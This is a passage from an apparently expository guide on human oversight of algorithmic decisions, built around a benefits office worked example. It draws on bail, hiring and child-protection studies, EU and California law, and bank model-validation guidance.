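The model is right slightly more often than the officer even when it recommends refusal, by 54 claims to 51. A rule based on accuracy alone would therefore let the model prevail in both rows. Suppose that a wrongful refusal costs £500, as in the earlier calculation on checking, and that a wrongful payment costs £200 after the office has recovered what it can. If the model always prevails, the disputed claims produce 51 wrongful refusals and 34 wrongful payments, at a cost of £32,300. If the officer always prevails, the cost is £51,300. If the office approves every disputed claim, it makes 88 wrongful payments, at a cost of £17,600.

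The cheapest of these rules lets the model approve a claim over the officer's objection but not refuse one. It produces three more errors than always following the model, but its errors cost a little over half as much in total. This result depends on the cost assigned to each kind of error. If a wrongful payment cost more than about £472, the model should also be able to refuse a claim over the officer's objection. Because claimants bear the cost of wrongful refusals and taxpayers bear the cost of wrongful payments, somebody with authority over the office's policy should set these figures, rather than the model's developers.

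Debevoise & Plimpton make the same argument about skin cancer. A dermatologist and a program that reads photographs are each 90 per cent accurate, but they make mistakes on different moles. If the clinic biopsies a mole whenever either suspects cancer, it will remove more harmless moles and miss fewer cancers. The firm notes that false alarms matter more with mammograms, because a breast biopsy is more painful, invasive and costly.

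Limited capacity can also rule out acting on every alarm. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) describes the hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which records about 15,000 calls a year about possible child abuse or neglect. Missing a child at risk can be fatal, but an investigation burdens the family, and the county cannot investigate every call. A hotline that investigated every call flagged by either the worker or the software might have nobody left for the most urgent cases.

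### Outcomes that nobody observes

These calculations assume that the office knows which claims were valid. Often an organisation can check only some of its decisions, and what it decided determines which ones. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem. A bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it. The benefits office may audit the claims it pays but learn of a wrongful refusal only if the claimant appeals. If it judged officers only by audits of paid claims, an officer who refused nearly everybody would look excellent.

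Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) faced this problem in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a study of bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city. Judges saw a risk score and a recommendation before deciding whether to release defendants before trial. The study measured misconduct, defined as missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime. Detained defendants had little opportunity for either, so the researchers could not tell from the data whether judges were right to detain them. They considered both extremes, that none or all of these defendants would have committed misconduct if released, and could only place the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm between 0 and 98 per cent.

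They narrowed this range by using the court's method of assigning cases. Judges worked rotating shifts, so chance largely determined which judge a defendant faced, and defendants with similar scores were comparable across judges. If one judge releases nearly everyone below a certain score, her cases show how that whole group behaves, including the kind of people stricter judges detain. Where no judge was that lenient, the researchers extended the trend across judges to estimate what would happen if everyone in the group went free.

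They could then compare each judge with the algorithm:

ΔM = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

A positive ΔM means the judge's decisions led to more misconduct than the algorithm's would have. The comparison holds the release rate fixed because otherwise a strict judge might look more skilled just by detaining more people.

A benefits office with few officers and no random assignment could not easily copy this method. But unlike the bail researchers, it can reopen a sample of refused claims and find out whether they were valid.

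### Judges and hiring managers

The bail study covered 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges overrode 12 per cent of the recommendations to release and 54 per cent of the recommendations to detain. On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm, an increase of about 15 per cent. Nearly 70 per cent of the judges made overrides that were no better than random. Ninety per cent did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 per cent did better. Angelova and colleagues reported the same split when they published the work in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025.

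The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, but they seem to have made better use of private information. In a survey, they attached more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges attached more to demographic factors such as race. Weaker judges also overreacted to recent events. *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that after they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent felony while on pretrial release, their release rates for other defendants fell by up to about 12 percentage points over the next few work periods. Better judges' rates showed no similar fall.

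A court that wanted to reserve the final say for its best judges would have had trouble identifying them. Even with an average of about 600 cases per judge, the estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to do this reliably. The court could not have used experience instead, because the better judges and the others had similar amounts of it, although the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

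The conclusion also depends on the judges having only one legitimate aim. In this city the law allowed them to consider only the risk of misconduct, and the results were similar when the researchers counted different kinds of misconduct. An officer who may also consider hardship could do her job properly and still look inaccurate by such a measure.

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015), an older study, found a similar pattern at 15 firms that introduced an online test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could still hire whom they liked. New employees stayed about 25 per cent longer once a workplace had adopted the test. The study used length of stay as its main measure of a good hire because turnover was expensive for these firms, where the median employee left after 99 days.

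They then looked at 91,000 hires by 445 managers after the test arrived. A manager made an exception by hiring a yellow applicant over a green one, or a red applicant over a yellow or green one. Managers whose exception rates were one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed for about 6 per cent less time, even after the researchers accounted for differences between locations and applicant pools.

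Nobody could observe how long a rejected applicant would have stayed, but some applicants whom a manager passed over were hired at the same workplace in a later month. These greens and yellows stayed roughly 14 and 12 per cent longer, respectively, than the reds hired ahead of them. For greens passed over in favour of yellows, the difference was only 4 per cent and too imprecise to be conclusive. At the firms that recorded output per hour, there was no sign that exceptions brought in faster workers, which could have justified them.

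The researchers could not see job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have been cases where every green applicant had declined. They also warn against applying the result to more skilled work. These recruiters were hiring for simple, individual tasks and generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

### Child-protection workers

In child protection, the evidence is more favourable to people. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied Allegheny County's hotline after a technical fault made its software show some wrong scores. The software used administrative records to rate each referral from 1 to 20. If it predicted a high enough risk that a child would be placed outside the home, it labelled the referral a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close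 it.

The researchers recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen, using 11,802 referrals from before and after the tool's introduction. Workers investigated 66 per cent of the referrals that carried the mandatory label and 57 per cent of those that carried it by mistake. They were right to investigate the mislabelled referrals less often, but they still investigated more than half of them.

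They were better at noticing when a score was too low. Among referrals with displayed scores of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those the software had underestimated and around 30 per cent of the others. Investigators opened cases for more than half of the underestimated referrals they visited in that range and 15 per cent of the rest. This is some evidence that the workers had found real problems, although it too covers only investigated families.

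De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest two reasons for this success. Workers could still see the original records, which were often correct when the score was not, and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. It is unclear whether people who had always worked with the score would have done as well. The study also uses the correctly calculated score as the standard, so it is stronger evidence that workers could detect a fault in the software than that they could judge risk better than software that was working correctly.

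*Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated the team's earlier study of the same county, using corrected data the county had supplied. The tool alone would have sent investigators to 67.9 per cent of Black children and 50.0 per cent of white children, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Workers using the tool produced a gap of 7.1 points. These figures were close to the original ones.

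In the original analysis, the tool alone was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than workers using it, but in the new analysis it was 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues said they could no longer clearly conclude which was better. They added that the workers and the tool were not predicting the same thing, and that predictions could affect the outcomes used to judge them. An organisation that gives the final say to whichever side leads by two points may be basing that decision on how the data were cleaned.

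*Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025, revised February 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence, from a randomised trial elsewhere in the United States with a sample of 4,681. Teams of about five social workers reviewed reports of possible maltreatment and decided which families to investigate. For a random set of families, they could also consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether a child would enter foster care. They did so in at least 73 per cent of those decisions and remained free to ignore the score.

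Children in the group with scores had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated the same share of families overall and did not simply send more investigators to high-scoring children. The teams' discussion notes suggest that the score made it easier to piece together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what had recently changed. They may also have considered whether an investigation would help, not just how much risk the child faced.

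Hospital records help with selective labels here because they covered children whether or not anyone had investigated the family. But the trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, since this was legally and practically impossible. Grimon and Mills therefore estimated how it would have performed, and concluded that workers with the tool probably outperformed it. That conclusion depends on a model, unlike the finding that scores improved the workers' decisions, which is based on randomisation.

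The contrast with bail is probably due partly to the information available. The bail judges usually decided from a written report before a hearing of less than five minutes, while the social workers had details of the current allegation, looked up further records and discussed each case together. Grimon and Mills also regard their result as consistent with a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, but tended to gain when the people outperformed the AI. Angelova and colleagues report that a 2023 radiology study by Agarwal and colleagues found that AI predictions improved professionals' accuracy on average only when the professionals also had contextual information.

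All the override studies concern tools that calculated a score from a fixed set of records or answers, and the bail, hiring and Allegheny data predate 2021. A current language model may also be able to read the claimant's letters and the notes of her phone calls. The officer would then have less private information than the social workers did, so the office should not take its values of h and m from a published study.

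### Reasons to leave the final say with a less accurate person

An office may still have reasons to let an officer overrule a more accurate model. In the worked example, doing so in every dispute loses 50 correct decisions per 1,000 claims. If a reason doesn't justify that loss, the office should look for a way to achieve the same thing with fewer wrong decisions.

One reason to give a person the final say is accountability. Somebody should answer for a decision to stop a family's income, and it would be unfair to blame an officer for a refusal she had no power to prevent. But the office could instead hold the manager who gave the model the final say accountable for the results. Accountability also doesn't necessarily make people better at overriding a model. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) examines bail judges who faced competitive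 partisan elections. Just before an election, these judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but they returned to normal shortly afterwards. Misconduct rates changed little. Scrutiny may have encouraged the judges to choose whatever was easiest to defend.

Contestability is a claimant's ability to challenge a decision and have it reconsidered. It requires a person who can examine the file, give reasons and reverse the result, but that person could hear appeals instead of having the final say in every initial disagreement with the machine. This costs less if wrongly refused claimants appeal, but if only one in five does, appeals can correct at most a fifth of wrongful refusals. Contestability is therefore a better argument for giving a person the final say over refusals than over approvals, which few claimants will want to challenge.

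Legitimacy concerns whether people accept the decision-maker's right to decide. Grimon and Mills cite a 2025 Pew survey in which most of the public were not optimistic about AI's benefits in areas such as criminal justice. A human final say may reassure such people, but it cannot remove every kind of distrust. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research with communities affected by child welfare systems, whose views of fairness depended on general distrust of the system and on how it communicated risk. Legitimacy matters most for questions with no correct answer, where letting the officer decide does not reduce accuracy.

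People may also lose their skill if they never have the final say. Espinal Maya describes an economic model in which an employer may be right to withhold authority from an AI that performs better than its staff, because staff who cannot decide have less incentive to develop their judgment. This is theory, and only 14 of the 120 papers he reviewed dealt with decision authority. But the Allegheny fault shows why skill could be worth preserving. If a faulty update cut the benefits model's accuracy from 90 to 60 per cent, the officer would be right in about four out of five disagreements. The office would then need officers who could still decide claims themselves, though it would not need to give them the final say while the model was working well.

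Private information is the easiest of these reasons to test, but having it is not enough. Most of the bail judges had it and still did worse than the algorithm. The office should find out for which kinds of claim its officers' overrides have usually proved right, and give officers the final say on those claims. Some disputes will disappear if officers can add what they know to the record. An officer who learns that an employer has closed can enter the correct income and run the model again. If the model has no field for what she knows, such as that a letter went to an old address, she needs the power to override it.

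## Deciding who may rely on an output

Once the benefits office knows how accurate its model and its officers are on different kinds of claim, it has to turn those figures into permissions that an officer can apply to the file in front of her. For each role and each kind of claim, it can choose one of four rules:

- She may rely on the output, which means acting on it without examining it.
- She may rely on it only after a check, such as comparing an income figure with the payslips.
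- She may not rely on it alone, and needs grounds for the decision that would hold without it.
- She must rely on it, except in circumstances that the office has listed.

Checking an output is different from having independent grounds for a decision, though the two are easily confused. Suppose the model recommends refusing a claim because it infers that the claimant has an undeclared partner. An officer who confirms that a second person has a bank account at the address has checked the output, but she still has no grounds of her own, because that person might be a lodger. The claimant's own statement that the two live as a couple would give her those grounds.

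### Matching the rule to the claim

The office's earlier figures are enough to sort most claims. The model is right on 70 per cent of the 200 self-employed claims and 95 per cent of the rest. A wrongful refusal costs £500 and a wrongful payment £200. If 60 per cent of claims in each group are valid, and the model is equally accurate on valid and invalid claims, its recommendations divide as follows.

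| Recommendation | Claims a month | Wrong | Expected loss per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve, not self-employed | 472 | 16 | £7 |
| Refuse, not self-employed | 328 | 24 | £37 |
| Approve, self-employed | 108 | 24 | £44 |
| Refuse, self-employed | 92 | 36 | £196 |

A full check costs £20 in officer time. Checking the 472 approvals in the first row would cost £9,440 and prevent at most £3,200 of wrongful payments, so officers may reasonably rely on those approvals without a check. Free reliance suits outputs like these, where errors are rare and inexpensive, because it leaves officers more time for other files. It depends on the measured error rate being accurate, so someone has to monitor that rate for changes.

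For the 328 refusals in the second row, a check is worth £20 if it catches more than about 55 per cent of the errors. A check that caught half of them would save about £18 a claim. The office might still require that check, because £500 is an average and some refused claimants will lose their homes.

Checking the model's figures against the invoices is a weaker safeguard for self-employed claimants, because the figures may all match while the assessment of an irregular income is wrong. Of the model's recommendations, 36 of 92 refusals and 24 of 108 approvals were wrong, so the office should require the officer to decide these claims from the file and treat the recommendation as one piece of evidence.

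Compulsory reliance suits the monthly totals, because the office wants claimants with identical records to receive identical amounts. An officer who adds up the payments by hand is more likely to introduce a mistake than to find one. She still needs the listed exceptions for missing and duplicated records, because such errors make the total wrong even when the addition is correct.

Requiring workers to rely on an output is harder to defend when they must answer for a judgment they did not make. Lee and colleagues interviewed 16 workers in the United States, five of them in finance. There, automated underwriting systems approved or denied loans, and staff told the customers. The staff needed reasons they could repeat to a customer and alternatives they could offer. The interviews show that an organisation that adopts such an arrangement owes its staff both, but 16 interviews cannot establish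 how common these arrangements are.

Lee and colleagues also describe workplaces where norms or co-workers' expectations make following the output the default, without any formal order. Permission to rely on an output can therefore become a requirement in practice, especially if managers penalise overrides or professionals fear liability for declining to follow a tool.

### Laws that require more than the output

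The EU's AI Act applies two of these rules at once to facial recognition. Article 14, as published by the European Commission, includes a rule for remote biometric identification, which picks people out at a distance by features such as their faces. An organisation using such a system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

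A second verifier helps most when the two make different mistakes. If each would accept one false match in ten and their errors were independent, both would accept one in a hundred. But a suspect's brother who looks like him may fool both, which pushes the figure back towards one in ten. A recital to the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows the two verifiers to come from one or more organisations and to include the person operating the system, so the rule may add only one person who was not already involved.

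The two-person requirement also has a wide exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, which applies when the requirement would be disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these fields can deprive someone of their liberty.

However, the European Commission's *Article 26* separately bars police who search recorded footage from relying solely on such a system's output for a decision with an adverse legal effect on someone. Two officers who agree that the faces match have checked the output, but they may still have no evidence, such as a phone record or a witness, that the man was near the shop.

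Under California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, a health insurer may not let software deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, must make these decisions after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The restriction applies to adverse decisions, so an insurer can still use software to approve treatment.

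Requiring a clinician to make a decision ensures that the decision-maker is qualified, but not that she forms her own view. If an insurer showed her "deny" before she opened the patient's history, it could formally comply while the software still largely determined the outcome. The same problem arises under California's September 2026 law on AI-only firing if a manager merely signs what the system proposes.

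### What a person needs before she may rely

Competence is the first consideration, and EU law sets a stricter standard for staff who oversee high-risk AI systems than for other staff. Article 26 of the AI Act requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For staff in general, the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law amending the Act, requires organisations to support AI literacy but not to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. An office that sent everyone on a general AI course might satisfy the literacy duty and still have nobody competent to oversee its benefits model.

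Training has to cover the particular system. Under Article 14, overseers should understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. An officer using the benefits model should know that its error rate is six times as high for the self-employed, and what the confidence figure on her screen measures. The office could test her on closed claims that include some of the model's known mistakes, and grant her the right to rely on its output once she has shown that she can find them.

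She also needs authority to depart from the output. Article 14 gives the override power to overseers, who need not be the people using the system. The wording appears to let an office require its officers to follow the recommendation and allow only a supervisor to reverse it. That power would be of little use unless the supervisor saw the doubtful cases. *Keeping an Eye on AI* makes the general point that to intervene, a person must be able both to recognise a problem and to act on it.

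An AI literacy duty has applied in the EU since February 2025, but Articles 14 and 26 do not bind anyone yet. The Omnibus left their wording unchanged but postponed their application. They will apply to high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, and to those covered by EU product-safety law from 2 August 2028. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* places access to essential services in the Annex III group, which would probably include a benefits office in an EU country.

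California's privacy rules attach similar conditions to the decision itself. They govern businesses that use personal information in automated decisions, and apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Technology substantially replaces human decision-making when a business uses its output without "human involvement". JD Supra's *New CCPA Risk Assessment and Automated Decision-making Technology Regulations* and Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* both list three requirements for human involvement: the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

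Someone who clicks "accept" all day may satisfy much of the EU's Article 26 if she has the right training and formal powers, since the article is mainly about whom the organisation appoints. She would not meet California's definition, because she analyses nothing. Her employer would then be using automated decision-making technology, and consumers would have the right to get information about it and to opt out.

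A business can avoid those duties by providing enough human involvement, as the National Law Review explains, so it has an incentive to overstate its reviewers' role. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Draft Text of Regulations* (2024) would also have covered technology whose output was a key factor in a person's decision, such as a score that a reviewer treated as her primary factor. The final rules are narrower, and a lender whose staff read the whole file but give most weight to the score can fall outside them, so a lender's being outside the rules is poor evidence that the score has little influence.

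These rules are final. The California Privacy Protection Agency adopted them on 24 July 2025, the state's Office of Administrative Law approved them on 22 September, and their effective date is 1 January 2026, according to the agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology (ADMT)*. Foley & Lardner's *California Privacy Protection Agency Approves Draft Regulations* reports that businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions.

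American medical-device law deals in most detail with whether the user can see the basis for a recommendation. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but federal law exempts some software that advises clinicians. One condition of the exemption is that the software must be intended to let the clinician independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them when she diagnoses or treats a patient. Under its non-binding guidance on clinical decision support software, revised in January 2026, the FDA looks for a plain description of the software's purpose, the data it needs, how it reaches a recommendation and how well the developer has validated it. The agency generally treats software for urgent decisions as failing this condition, because the clinician would not have time for the review.

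Software that fails the test is subject to regulation as a device, which can mean that the FDA examines it before sale. The law thus accepts two grounds for trusting a recommendation, that the user can examine the reasoning or that somebody else has examined the product. The benefits office can use the same two grounds. An officer who cannot see why the model recommended approval may still rely on the recommendation if the office has tested the model on similar claims. If she can see the reasons but nobody has tested the model, she should rely on the recommendation only where those reasons are enough for her to decide the claim herself.

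The last condition is a stated purpose. Article 26 requires organisations to use a high-risk system as its instructions direct, and to suspend it if they have reason to think that even this use may present a serious enough risk. The benefits office should likewise limit each right to rely on an output to its stated purpose. Permission to use the model's output to decide a claim does not extend to selecting claimants for fraud interviews. The model's errors would affect different people in that use, and the office has not measured them for that purpose.

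### Relying on an output that someone else obtained

The supervisor who signs the office's letters acts on recommendations she has never seen. The Australian commander in The Cove's scenario acted on a recommendation that a partner's staff had obtained from a model he had not helped review. Both can decline to proceed, so they have the control that *Keeping an Eye on AI* asks for, but they lack the understanding to know when to decline.

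Some of that understanding can travel with the output. A person relying at a distance needs at least four things:

- its source, meaning the organisation and system that produced it, and the records it used, with their dates
- the model version, so that she can tell whether the test results she knows about still apply
- the confidence attached to it, and whether anyone has compared that figure with results on similar cases
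- the checks people have done, including who did them and what they left unchecked

On a benefits claim, this takes two lines. The officer might write that version 4 of the model recommended refusal with a confidence of 0.91, using income records up to 31 January, and that she compared the income with three payslips but did not contact the employer. The supervisor can then tell that the records would not show a job lost in February. If the officer had written only "income above limit, checked", the supervisor would not know the date of the records or that a model was used.

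That second kind of note is common in office work because people summarise. After two summaries, a model's inference that a claimant has a partner can become "claimant lives with partner", and the next reader will treat it as an established fact. An office can prevent this by requiring staff to keep any statement from a model labelled as such until someone has confirmed it from another source.

Losing the label also makes one source look like two. If a fraud unit and a housing office both report an undeclared partner, the officer may think the reports corroborate each other, even if both repeat the same model's inference. For the same reason, the commander should ask whether the partner's analysts identified the target before they saw the model's output.

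Confidence figures can mislead in a similar way when one system feeds another. Suppose the fraud unit's software is right about a claimant's household 90 per cent of the time, and the benefits model is right 90 per cent of the time when its information about the household is correct. Both steps will be right on only 81 per cent of claims. The officer will still see about 0.90 on her screen, because the benefits model treats the household information as correct.

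A distant decision-maker may also receive a selection of options without knowing what is missing. In *Human Judgment is the Artificial Intelligence Edge*, Aberman warns that analysts will defer to AI assessments that look authoritative and arrive fast, and that commanders will get decision packages shaped by the AI's framing. He offers no data for this prediction and has a commercial interest, since he runs an AI company. But he identifies a problem that a record of source, version, confidence and checks would miss. If a planning tool considered eight courses of action and forwarded three, the package should mention the other five and who or what removed them.

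A commander with ninety seconds to decide can make little use of more information, so partners who expect to share outputs should agree in advance which combinations are good enough to act on. They might accept a named model version's identification of vehicles if one person confirms it, but require live observation for people on foot. The commander would then only have to confirm that the case met an agreed condition. If the partner changed the model, the agreement would be suspended until someone had tested the new version.

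Corrections must also reach the people who relied on a faulty output. If the partner discovers a fault in last month's version, it can warn those people only if it knows who they are. Article 26 provides part of a channel for such warnings by requiring an organisation that finds a serious incident to inform the supplier first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The fraud unit and the benefits office would have to build their own channels, starting with a list of who receives which outputs.

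### A reliance table for the benefits office

The office can now write its rules on one page.

| Role | Approvals, not self-employed | Refusals, not self-employed | Self-employed claims, and disputes about effort to find work | Monthly totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainee | May not rely on the output alone: drafts a decision from the file first | May not rely on the output alone: drafts a decision from the file first | May not rely on the output alone: drafts a decision from the file first | Must rely, unless records are missing or duplicated |
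| Officer | May rely | May rely only after checking the income and the reason for refusal | May not rely on the output alone | Must rely, unless records are missing or duplicated |
| Supervisor | May rely on the officer's decision | May rely only after reading the officer's record of the check | May not rely on the output alone: needs the officer's written reasons | Must rely, unless records are missing or duplicated |
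| Appeals panel | May not rely on the output alone | May not rely on the output alone | May not rely on the output alone | May rely only after recalculating |

The trainee's row is strict because she cannot yet tell a good recommendation from a bad one. She writes down her decision before she sees the model's, and an officer then decides the claim. This takes extra time, but the office learns how accurate she is without help, which it needs to know before promoting her.

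The supervisor relies on the officer's note and does not repeat the officer's work. On self-employed claims, if the officer has not written a reason, she may not count the model's agreement as a reason to sign. If a refusal arrives without a record of the check, she sends it back.

The appeals panel is the only role that is not required to rely on any output. A claimant may be appealing because the total is wrong, so the panel must be able to depart from it. The panel can read the recommendation to find out how the office reached its decision, but it needs other grounds for upholding a refusal. California wrote its three-part definition for businesses, but it would also serve well as the panel's job description. A claimant must also know that a model was involved before she can challenge its role, and Article 26 will require organisations to tell people when a high-risk system of this kind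 helps to make decisions about them.

An officer who finds that the income records contradict the declared income may not rely on the output alone, whichever column of the table the claim falls in. The "may rely" entries apply only to the model version the office tested, so an update suspends them until someone repeats the test.

### Signs that a right is too broad or too narrow

A carefully worded right to rely on an output can still be too broad in practice. Under the rules in the table, officers must examine 528 claims a month, including 328 refusals that need a check and 200 self-employed claims that they decide from the file. If the office employs one officer with time for only 200, the other 328 decisions will be sent out marked as checked when no one has examined them. The office will then have allowed unchecked reliance on refusals without deciding to. It must either provide more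 officer time or acknowledge the unchecked reliance and adjust its expected losses to match.

Agreement rates can reveal the same problem on self-employed claims. The model is wrong on 60 of these 200 claims, and the officer, working unaided, is wrong on 30. If their errors were independent, they would disagree on 72 claims. Even if the model were wrong on every claim she got wrong, they would still disagree on 30. An officer who departs from the recommendation on only five of the 200 is therefore almost certainly following it, whatever the table requires. A single month may be unusual, so a manager should look at several.

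Another sign is that people use an output in ways no right covers. The office might discover that staff use the model's confidence score to decide whom to call first, or that a housing department has begun to ask for the score. These uses may be harmless, but nobody has tested the model for them. The office should either approve them with conditions or stop them.

If the right to rely on an output is too narrow, officers waste time on unnecessary checks. If they had to check all 1,000 recommendations, the 472 safe approvals would take up £9,440 of their time, and claimants in urgent need would wait while officers checked them. Officers who do too many pointless checks may also learn to do every check badly. When a manager sees checks completed in a few seconds, the cause could therefore be a rule that requires too many checks, and disciplining the officers would not fix it.

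Unapproved use of AI is harder to see. Suppose the office forbids officers to use AI for anything except the benefits model, and one of them pastes claimants' letters into a public chatbot to get summaries, then copies the summaries into the file as her own notes. She is still relying on AI, but because of the ban, the output reaches the file without the source, version, confidence and checks that would otherwise have accompanied it. Her supervisor believes the notes are the officer's own account of the letters. If the chatbot left out a sentence about a disabled child, nobody who reads the file later has reason to look for it. The claimants' personal details are also now with a company the office never assessed.

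The traces are indirect. Notes may become longer and more alike, or contain details that appear nowhere in the file. An officer may suddenly get through letters twice as fast. None of this is proof, since she may have become better at her job. The office will usually learn more by asking its staff what they use and promising not to punish honest answers.

What the office should do next depends on why officers use the chatbot. If they cannot read the letters in the time they have, a narrow right to use AI may be safer than a ban they ignore. The office could provide an approved tool for summarising letters and require officers to read the original before any refusal. If officers use the chatbot to decide whether a claimant made a reasonable effort to find work, the office should keep the ban and enforce it. Unapproved use is good evidence that staff want help, but the office still has to judge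 whether it can safely allow that help.

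## Deciding who validates the system

The office's reliance table depends on error rates that somebody has to measure, such as the 30 per cent for self-employed claims. Several parties could do this, and each sees a different part of the system: the developer that sells the model, the project team that bought it, a separate unit in the organisation, an outside body, or the officers who use the recommendations.

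| Candidate | What it can see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The code, the training data and results from other customers | The office's records, and what officers do with a recommendation |
| Project team | The contract, the intended use and the office's records | The code and training data |
| Separate internal unit | The office's records, later outcomes and officers' working habits | The code and training data, unless the contract gives access |
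| Outside body | Results from several organisations, if they share them | Local rules and habits, until somebody explains them |
| Officers | Whole files, and facts that never reached the record | The overall error rate, and mistakes they share with the model |

None of them sees enough to validate the model alone. The developer may know that it trained the model mostly on salaried claimants, but not that this office stores four-weekly pay in a field marked "monthly". An officer may notice that the model counts a taxi driver's fuel costs as income, but not know how often it has done so. The office needs to gather evidence from several of these parties and have one party judge it.

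### Why the judge should not gain from approval

A supplier that discovers the 30 per cent error rate may lose the sale by reporting it. That incentive can distort the result even if nobody lies. The supplier's tester may choose claims with tidy records, most of which come from salaried workers, or report only that the model is right 90 per cent of the time. The office's project team has a similar but weaker incentive if its manager has promised savings that depend on the model.

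Officers gain nothing from the sale, but they are poor judges for other reasons. Two American bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), explain in *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) that users tend to question the parts of a model that affect their own measured performance, and are less likely to challenge a result that suits them. An officer has little reason to look for overpayments if she rarely hears complaints about them and her manager counts how many claims she clears.

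An outside reviewer charges fees and needs time to learn the organisation's data and systems, and the regulators advised banks to weigh both against the benefit of another critic. They also expected banks to have someone in-house who could understand and evaluate the reviewer's work. An organisation without such a person has to trust the consultant without checking, just as it would have trusted the supplier.

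In *Beyond Explainability*, Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025) call for independent bodies to evaluate high-risk systems and for public funding of shared test data and computing power. This would help a small benefits office that cannot afford its own validators. However, they do not test how well such bodies work, and shared data would not describe this office's claimants. They argue more persuasively that a clear explanation cannot replace validation, citing research in which explanations increased people's trust in wrong recommendations.

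### How American bank regulators divided the work

The 2011 guidance, which bankers know by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7, is the most developed scheme for assigning these roles. Its central idea is "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get them corrected. The regulators held that effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence.

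Validators have better incentives when they are separate from the developers and when their pay and appraisals reward critical reviews. Competence includes technical skill and familiarity with the business that uses the model. Influence requires explicit authority, standing in the organisation and support from senior managers. A bank can look for evidence of validators' influence by counting the times it changed or restricted a model because of their findings.

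An arrangement can meet two of these conditions and still fail. Suppose a skilled analyst at the benefits office finds the problem with self-employed claims and has no stake in the model, but reports to the manager who bought the model. If that manager can ignore her report, the validation may not lead to any change.

The regulators generally wanted validators who neither developed nor used the model and had no stake in the result. They allowed developers and users to do some of the testing if an independent party reviewed it critically and did further work of its own. They accepted that separate reporting lines do not guarantee objectivity, and told banks to judge independence by what validators did.

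The scheme also makes a model's owner, usually in the business unit, accountable for how the bank uses the model and how well it performs. Control staff manage the validation and can restrict the model's use. Internal auditors check whether the others, including the validator, have done their jobs. An auditor who helped to validate models should not assess the system for managing them.

In the benefits office, the head of claims could own the model, and a head-office analysis unit could validate it and have the power to suspend its use. The internal auditor would check that the unit had tested the right version and that somebody had acted on its findings. The head of claims could then argue for keeping the model but would not decide whether it passes.

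SR 11-7 also divides validation into three elements. The first is a review of the model's conceptual soundness. For the office, this includes checking whether the developer trained the model to predict entitlement or to imitate past officers, whose mistakes it would then repeat. The second is ongoing monitoring, which includes checking that the data feeding the model remain accurate. The third is outcomes analysis, which compares the model's outputs with what turned out to be true.

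Monitoring should also cover overrides. The regulators regarded a high override rate, or overrides that consistently improve results, as a common sign that a model needs revision. In the earlier example, the officers were right in 51 of the 72 disagreements about self-employed claimants. That record would give a validator grounds to send the model back to its developer, even if the model's overall accuracy had not changed.

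A bank that buys a model from a vendor still has these duties. Under SR 11-7, it should obtain the vendor's test results and documentation of the model's development and limitations, then validate its own use of the model. If the vendor will not disclose the code, the bank can check whether the outputs respond sensibly to small changes in the inputs, or compare the outputs with those of another model. It should also track the model's performance using its own customers' outcomes.

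The regulators based this scheme on supervisory and industry experience, and cited no measured comparison between banks that followed it and banks that did not. The scheme is therefore better evidence of how to divide the work than of how many errors the division prevents.

### What changed in 2026, and where generative AI falls

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026). Under the new guidance, models should still be subject to effective challenge by people with expertise, enough independence to be objective, and the standing to bring about changes.

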